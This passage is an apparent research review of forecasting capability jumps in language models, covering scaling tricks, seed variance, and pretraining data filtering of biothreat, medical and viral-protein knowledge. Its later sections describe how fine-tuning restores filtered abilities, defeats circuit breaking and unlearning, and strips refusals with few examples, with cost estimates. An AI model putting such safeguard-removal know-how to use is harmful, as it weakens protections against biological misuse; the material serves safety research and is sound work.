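A forecaster can detect progress too small for the usual test to show by letting a model try each problem many times. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses repeated attempts to predict an expensive model's results from those of cheaper ones.

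Another method is to make the problems easier by known amounts. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. They tested the Delphi series of models on GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until about 10²² FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%.

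The researchers then fitted one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both model scale and the amount of help, and used it to predict accuracy without help. Their most accurate version used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%, and this version predicted that score to within 3 percentage points using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

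This is a large improvement, and it suggests that small models with identical scores of zero can differ in measurable ways. But the models in each family were trained in the same way and differed only in scale, so the result gives no reason to think the method would predict a jump caused by a change in the training mixture. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give a reason for caution in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. In the existing results they reviewed, task performance closely followed a simple linear trend only 39% of the time, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

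### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue from more than 1,000 experiments that supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a model that suddenly does well on many tests has become better at using examples, rather than acquiring a separate ability for each test.

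Models fine-tuned to follow instructions can do many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict this account. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned 90 models on instructions, starting from base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and compared each with its base model. The 13-billion-parameter base model did little better than chance without examples, but when given examples, base models tended to do well on the tasks that their fine-tuned versions did well on. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning does not remove the limits set by pretraining data, and that larger models are better at drawing on that data.

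The study's conclusion is compatible with the data explanation, since examples in a prompt may work only if pretraining included enough related material. But the study did not vary the pretraining data. Most theories would also predict a correlation between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so finding one does little to explain why either model can do a task.

The examples alone also don't explain a jump with scale. GPT-3 models of every size received the same kind of arithmetic prompts, but only the larger ones did well. Something about the larger models let them use the examples better, which still needs explaining.

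A forecaster can test models with and without examples in the prompt to find out how much of a score depends on prompting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends removing examples and varying prompts before claiming that an ability is emergent. For hazardous abilities, the result with the best available prompt matters more, because a malicious user can supply examples too.

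### Whether hidden hazardous abilities are unlikely

Some of the researchers found Lu and colleagues' results reassuring. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity new study finds* (2024) announced that language models could not gain new skills without explicit instruction and so were "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, said the fear that a model might do something completely unexpected and dangerous was not valid. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said more cautiously that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all. Her university's announcement, TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), said in its headline that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet) possible".

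The experiments don't justify the reassuring conclusion. If a model can do something dangerous only when a user gives it instructions and examples, anyone who writes a good prompt can still use that ability, and evaluators who use poor prompts could miss it. Tests of existing models also can't rule out abilities in later ones, particularly when developers change the training data or add new kinds of training.

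According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model gained its security skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and became so good at security tasks that the company restricted its release. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, was even better at tasks such as developing exploits. A dangerous ability can develop without training aimed at it. The University of Bath's forecast that models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills was wrong.

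The training data was probably relevant to this ability even if nobody had labeled it as security data, because finding a security flaw draws heavily on understanding code. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack of that kind. Lu and colleagues may therefore be right that such abilities build on more ordinary ones, which would help forecasters, but the claim that models are therefore safe has not held up. A forecaster should watch related skills such as coding as well as the hazardous skill itself.

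### Luck in training

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers usually train one model of each size, and a jump on their chart may reflect an unlucky run at one size and a lucky run at the next.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to measure the effect of chance. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers and others could not, although they had the same design and training task. As models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most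 common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

For example, suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Models that learn it score 90%, and the rest score zero. The average score over many runs would rise steadily from 9% to 81%. But a developer who trained one model of each size could easily see scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that only models of the third size or larger can learn the skill.

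Even when chance affects whether a model learns an ability, the model still needs enough capacity. In the addition experiment, runs succeeded only when models had at least three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, at least two attention heads per layer. This minimum was below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single series of models could lead researchers to overestimate the size an ability requires.

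### How data changes the odds

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether more relevant data could have the same effect as a larger model. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The table shows the results on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

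| Parameters | MMLU questions' share of the data | Results across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Scores near zero mean that a model did not produce a valid answer letter. At 10%, the two clusters also appeared in the loss on the answers, so all-or-nothing marking did not create them. The loss on the training data, however, formed a single smooth cluster.

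This is good evidence that data and model size can both change the odds of learning the same thing. It is less informative about how a model first acquires knowledge, because the researchers took models that already knew the material and damaged them, and much of what the models relearned was the question format.

More data does not guarantee success. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds for each data mixture. Models could learn either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler rule based on word order. When sentences that favored the correct rule reached 10% of the data, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some models still learned the wrong rule even when all the sentences favored the correct one. The researchers suggest the data may not have been varied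 enough.

Chance seems to matter more for rare material in ordinary text as well. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on common tokens than on rare ones. Late in training, larger models moved back toward agreement while smaller ones did not.

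### The search for attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues offer a reason why learning can depend on luck. A model uses earlier text through its attention heads, which must pick out the right tokens. To continue a repeated sequence, for instance, some heads must attend to the previous token and others to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared. Until the model learns such an attention pattern, it makes little visible progress.

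The researchers studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn earlier. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly, so the jump was visible in a continuous score.

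To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers compared a model's last saved version that failed with its first that succeeded. They copied only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version had apparently already learned most of what it needed except which parts of the input to attend to.

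They also tried to make abilities appear earlier by adding synthetic data. Before training 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, they trained some on 33 million tokens of artificial bracket sequences and others on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). They used four seeds.

With either kind of synthetic data, models learned sooner to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, even counting the extra training. Neither kind consistently helped models continue a numbered list. With one seed, a model given the cellular automata data learned to identify which of two people in a sentence received something, but it did not learn this from web text alone or after the bracket sequences. No model learned to copy a longer sequence. So synthetic data can make some abilities appear earlier, but four seeds are too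 few for firm conclusions, and the tasks were all elementary.

The timing of an ability can still be fairly predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Across six training setups with three seeds each, a formula based on the amount of text per training step explained about 97% of the variation in when these heads appeared. Chance may therefore matter most when a model is close to the limit of what it can learn. Dong's results fit this pattern, since they were consistent both above and below a critical share of relevant data.

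If chance affects whether a model learns an ability, forecasters need repeated training runs to estimate the probability that it will and how well it will perform if it does. If each small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. Even ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Developers may train the final large model only once, so even a good estimate of the odds could leave them unsure whether the ability will appear.

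## What happens when dangerous material is removed from training data

Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before a model is trained. It is the most direct test of whether an ability depends on particular data rather than scale alone. Researchers train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens but leave one subject out of one model's data. Both models should have the ability if scale alone produces it, but if it depends on the missing material, the filtered model should lack it until it is trained on that material. Researchers measure the difficulty of recovery by the fine-tuning data, compute or money the filtered model needs to match the unfiltered one.

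Kandpal and colleagues removed training data on a small scale, deleting the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions. Three later studies removed whole subjects: biological threats, medicine and viral proteins.

### How the researchers filtered the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in an annealing stage with extra scientific papers and instruction data. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, a language model picked 6,178 technical terms out of papers related to biological threats, and the filters flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the main stage and 9% of annealing. The milder filter did the same in the main stage but sent flagged annealing documents to a small classifier,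 which approved nearly half of them. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and every version of the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. One method dropped whole documents. Another used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens. They didn't train the model to predict the marked tokens, and in one variant they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so the model couldn't see them.

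Filtering individual tokens has an advantage over dropping whole documents because medical content is scattered. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but only half the tokens were medical in the documents that a classifier labeled as medical. Document-level filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still lets medical passages through.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered the training data of models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their narrowest filter removed the proteins of virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the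 sequences. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

### How much ability disappeared

Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams after some fine-tuning to follow instructions. Scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On open-ended health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, as judged by a language model. One filtered model, for example, wrote that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to botulism.

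This study shows that data matters, but it provides little evidence about rare data, because medicine is a common subject in educational web text. The study's classifier labeled 18% of the documents in that text as medical.

The viral proteins are closer to the rare material that might cause a capability jump. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the viral families that infect humans, about a thousandth of the data, the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins rose by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161, so removing the human-infecting families alone had nearly two thirds of the effect. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed almost the same.

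The largest protein models also became worse at two practical tasks. The first was ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, scored from 0 (no relation to laboratory results) to 1 (a perfect ranking). With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on viral proteins fell by 0.124. The second was predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, where accuracy on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points.

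O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge related to biological threats with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge someone might need before attempting something dangerous. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Training data | All questions | Questions guessable from the options | Other questions | Cloze |
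|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Milder filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

The strict filter brought the cloze score down to chance and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44.9% to 43.2%. With the milder filter, the MMLU score was 44.8%.

The loss does not seem to depend on crude filtering. The list includes terms like "bioinformatics" and "interferon response", so these filters also removed a great deal of ordinary biology, and the model might have lost general knowledge of the subject along with the material that worried the researchers. But when the researchers used the classifier to keep harmless documents in both stages of training, the cloze score was still only 25.7%.

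### Whether the biology test measures knowledge

A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. The unfiltered model scored no higher on the full test, even though it could read the questions.

The researchers therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, almost a third of the test. They also used cloze scoring on 1,076 questions that make sense without the answer options. Most of the strictly filtered model's above-chance performance on the full test, where it scored 39.9%, could come from tricks of this kind, so an evaluator who saw only that score might overestimate how much of the knowledge the filter had left in place.

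Another experiment supports that suspicion. The researchers added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false to the training data, expecting them to reduce the model's knowledge further, but scores often rose. False papers should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the model exploit patterns in the answers.

Filtering could also make a model seem to know less than it does. If the removed documents had included quizzes, the filtered model might have failed because it was less familiar with the question format, as many older models were in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on the same 99,000 or so extra multiple-choice documents, with the suspicious biology removed. Both gained about two points on the questions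 that are harder to guess, and the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8.

Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the gap, because the annealing data for both models included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data with many multiple-choice questions.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar check in the protein study. They trained their largest models to predict laboratory results for mutations in non-viral proteins, which gave the models practice at the task without showing them any viral proteins. The filtered model's score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, but the unfiltered model also improved, and its lead shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091. Lack of practice therefore explains perhaps a fifth of the filtered model's deficit, and missing content explains most of the rest.

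The drop to chance in the biothreat study was small, since the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze questions. The researchers trained their models just long enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50% on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 46% on the same cloze questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning a modest amount. It doesn't show whether filtering would work as well on a model that knows the subject in depth. The best available evidence on that is the effect of scale.

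### Why larger models lose more

In both studies that trained several sizes, filtering hurt the larger models more. Rathi and Radford express this as a slowdown in pretraining:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown from filtering is C/C₀(L), where C is the compute used to train the filtered model, L is that model's loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, dropping documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and hiding individual tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000.

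These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes because the researchers increased training data in step with model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated from the measurements. The true slowdown is clearly very large, but it could be quite different from 7,000.

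The effects of scale and data are easier to separate in protein models. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's ranking of viral mutations improved by 0.196. The model trained without viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

Scale did help with viral proteins even when the model had never trained on any, presumably because proteins share features. But most of the improvement needed both a larger model and the right data, which is strong evidence that scale is not enough by itself. Size still matters when the data is present, since the same viral proteins helped larger models much more. Filtering did not significantly reduce the ranking score for models below 650 million parameters, because they had learned little from the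 viral data in the first place.

Filtering studies are less informative about capability jumps. They compare a model that saw the material with one that saw hardly any of it, so they can't show how often the material must appear before a model begins to learn it. None of the three studies tested whether an ability appears suddenly at a certain model size.

The threshold argument also gives a reason to doubt that filtering will keep getting more effective as models grow. Filters miss some material, and if larger models can learn from rarer examples, a large enough model might learn the subject from what they miss, a possibility Rathi and Radford also raise. They found that even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective in models with up to 521 million parameters. Setting the filter to discard more text compensated for errors but somewhat weakened the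 abilities they wanted to keep.

Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who filters only the annealing data should therefore expect the model to retain much of what it learned earlier.

### What it costs to bring the ability back

Even if filtering kept a model from developing an ability, an attacker with a copy of the model can try to add that ability through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. The papers came from the collection used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so they were well suited to the test.

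Accounts conflict on whether the filtered models recovered the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues write that training on 305 million tokens was enough to recover it, and they estimate that such a run costs about 50 dollars. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the team that ran the experiment, reports that scores improved for every model but that the filtered models were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead researcher also puts them well below it.

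The team's own account is more reliable. The largest amount they tried was 305 million tokens, which restored only part of the ability. The confusion may come from the paper's summary, which describes resistance "up to" this amount and could be read to mean that resistance ended there. The 50 dollars is therefore the price of a partial recovery, and nobody has measured the price of a full one for these models. It could still be small, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of what the model saw in pretraining, and EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

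Data may cost an attacker more than compute. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, although this covered more than the biology papers. Genuinely hazardous material might be harder to collect. Protein data is easier to collect because most sequences are public.

Maiwald and colleagues did fully recover the lost performance by fine-tuning their filtered models on the missing viral proteins. They checked only at intervals whether each model had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size, so each result is a range. The table shows the compute needed to recover performance at predicting hidden amino acids, for the group of viral proteins that required the most. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and the token counts are calculated from the compute.

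| Parameters | Compute (exaFLOP) | Tokens (billions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | 0.25–0.42% |

At 3 billion parameters, this costs $47 to $79 in computing time. The models regained the ability to rank mutations sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOP. Fine-tuning made them slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the viral deficit that fine-tuning removed.

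The researchers suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the increase would have to be very large. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, a protein model with 300 billion parameters would need roughly $5,000 to $8,000 of computing time, which many organizations could afford.

### Why the recovery share falls in one study and rises in another

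Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, and they present this as contradicting Rathi and Radford's result. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two studies divided the amount of fine-tuning by different quantities.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their smallest model trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and their largest on about 36 billion. If both recovered after 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, that would be 0.8% of pretraining for the small model and 0.03% for the large one. Even if the large model needed ten times as many tokens as the small one, its share would still be lower, at about 0.3%.

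In the protein study, every model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share could rise only if the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. That number clearly rose between the models with 150 million and 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the ranges overlap, so the number might have stayed the same or fallen slightly.

There may also be a real difference between the two subjects. Maiwald and colleagues observed that larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning but also start further behind. In their experiments, the larger gap outweighed the faster learning, but the balance could be different with medical text. For someone estimating how much compute an attack needs, the absolute amount matters more than the share. Training on each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the total can rise even when the share falls.

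### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. If they worked, a developer could skip filtering the training data. Comparing unlearning with filtering also helps show whether a model lacks an ability or merely fails to display it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, though circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more and filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. Fine-tuning on only a small part of the 305 million tokens of biothreat papers then brought the circuit-broken model back to the unfiltered model's level.

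Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text chosen without regard to biological threats. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. Wikipedia could not have taught the circuit-broken model what it needed for the test, so the model must have retained that knowledge. The filtered models apparently had little hidden knowledge.

The results of the medical experiments were more modest. Rathi and Radford used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of a subject toward random noise. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model began with about three times the loss on medical text of the model trained with hidden tokens, but it caught up with the unfiltered model first. The table shows how much medical text each filtered model needed to catch up, relative to the unlearned model.

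| How the researchers removed medicine | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Dropping documents | 1.5 |
| Not learning to predict medical tokens | 3 |
| Hiding medical tokens | 13 |

Rathi and Radford found that removing whole documents, the method closest to that of O'Brien and colleagues, was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage. The studies used different subjects, model sizes, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so neither figure is a general rule. One likely reason for the difference is that Rathi and Radford's document filter left many medical tokens in the data, while O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little.

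The initial drop in ability was also a poor predictor of how long the effect would last. The unlearned model showed the least knowledge at first but was the easiest to restore. To find out whether a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to try training it. Developers can use the same test on models whose data they did not filter.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

A filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

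Filtering therefore removed facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and draw an answer from it. An unfiltered model's small remaining lead may come from combining what it reads with what it already knows.

Filtering protects less well when a model can search the web, because the model can use dangerous passages it finds there. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it. That is reasonable when one abstract answers the question, but less so when the task requires finding and combining many papers. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made models worse at using the passages. None of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt.

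Filtering also works poorly against general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Two earlier studies found that models trained on data without toxic content were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of those studies. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt.

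They suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge. A model can build a toxic sentence from words found in harmless text. If they are right, filtering should work best on the rare facts for which scarce data best explains capability jumps.

None of the three studies tested removing a general skill, such as finding flaws in software. Removing that skill would be hard without also removing much of the data that teaches a model to program. Claude Mythos Preview gained its security skills without training aimed at them, so removing documents about hacking might have made little difference to those skills.

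A model can learn to recognize a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Models trained without medical documents did worse and also refused many ordinary questions. The researchers think that a model can learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and that this is easier than judging whether a familiar statement is harmful.

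### From test scores to real danger

All three studies measured proxies for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, which tests factual knowledge, and they acknowledge that causing biological harm may require other abilities, such as working with images or using tools over many steps. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links protein models' scores to biological risk.

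A model that scores at chance on a proxy test may still be dangerous in ways the test does not cover. A model may also be less dangerous than its score suggests. One that recovers its score after $80 of fine-tuning has regained the ability to predict viral proteins, but turning those predictions into a working virus would take laboratory skills that the test does not measure.

In the largest protein model, filtering lowered the score for ranking mutations by an average of 0.124, but the drop varied widely between virus families. It was 0.342 on six tests of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and 0.018 on nine tests of the influenza family. Filtering usually lowered scores most for the families that the unfiltered model had predicted best. A developer who looked only at the average could not tell which viruses the filter had affected.

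Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per size and dataset, so chance variation in training could explain some of the differences between sizes. They also tried only one kind of fine-tuning and warn that other attacks may need fewer resources. The amount of fine-tuning they report was enough to recover the capability, but it may not be the minimum.

### Developers' own filtering

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Anthropic researchers published a filtering study that year, which Rathi and Radford cite as evidence that removing documents can suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi is also affiliated with Anthropic,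 but Rathi and Radford's own study used small research models, not a commercial product.

More recent documentation can be just as incomplete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and content that is not safe for work. It leaves filtering for specific harms to future work, and its account of the filtering does not measure how the model's abilities changed. An outside forecaster could not estimate from this description what the model had failed to learn.

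Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins and found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm elsewhere.

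Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its potentially dangerous abilities improved. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much ability the filter had removed or what share of it the fine-tuning restored.

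## When a small fine-tuning dataset is enough to unlock an ability

The largest filtered protein model from Maiwald and colleagues needed around a billion tokens of viral proteins to match its unfiltered counterpart. Other researchers have raised a language model's score on a hard math competition by 20 to 40 points with about a thousand examples. The protein model had to learn something new, while the math model probably already had most of what it needed.

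A model may score zero on a task because it refuses to do it, has trained on too few examples of it, or lacks the necessary knowledge. The amount of fine-tuning data it needs depends largely on which of these is the cause.

### Refused, unpracticed and missing abilities

Imagine that someone asks a model to translate a recipe from Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, and gets nothing useful back.

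A model that reads Sorbian well may fail to translate it because its developer trained it to refuse translation requests. Fine-tuning then only has to change whether it answers. Alternatively, the model may have read plenty of Sorbian and English and be able to give the meaning of single words, but have seen hardly any full translations. In that case, fine-tuning has to show it how to combine what it knows. Or pretraining may have included almost no Sorbian, so fine-tuning has to supply the vocabulary and grammar.

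A rough calculation shows why the data needed can differ by orders of magnitude. Choosing whether to answer or refuse takes one bit of information. Matching each of 5,000 Sorbian words to one of 5,000 meanings takes about 12 bits per word, or 61,000 bits in total. If the model must see each word 20 times, it needs at least 10,000 ten-word sentences, and far more if they come from ordinary text, where most words are rare. Learning how to translate falls between these extremes, because the same procedure works for every recipe and the examples don't have to include every word.

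Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose there are 100 examples and the finished model's loss is 1 bit. If the loss is 9 bits on the first example and 1 bit on all the others, the total is 8 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If the loss falls evenly from 9 bits to 1 over the whole dataset, the total is 400 bits, and the model had much more to learn.

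*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's maximum performance if the model already has the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap.

An ordinary test score can't show in advance whether a small fine-tuning dataset will unlock an ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score. Even fast improvement early in fine-tuning may only mean that the model is learning the answer format.

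The type of training also doesn't determine whether a model gained a new ability or unlocked one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough worked examples can give a model behaviors it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviors more common.

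### How little data it takes to remove a refusal

Refusals are usually the easiest of the three to change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken it by accident. They cite a case in which as few as ten unrelated examples undid unlearning.

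In the Sorbian example, the fine-tuning data might not need to contain any Sorbian. A few translations from French could be enough to teach the model that it is allowed to translate.

Tse and colleagues also report that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capabilities more in larger models. A forecaster who tests only models with safeguards could therefore underestimate larger models by more than smaller ones.

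### A thousand examples of reasoning

LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, popularized the idea that a small dataset can be enough to unlock an ability the model hasn't practiced. They found that about 1,000 examples could be enough to make a pretrained model respond in the way users prefer. They proposed that the model had learned nearly everything in pretraining and needed only to learn a style of answering.

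Two studies in 2025 extended this to difficult math. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in math, and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each. They chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The table compares the resulting model's scores, in percent correct, with those from other choices of data. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American high school competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

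| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

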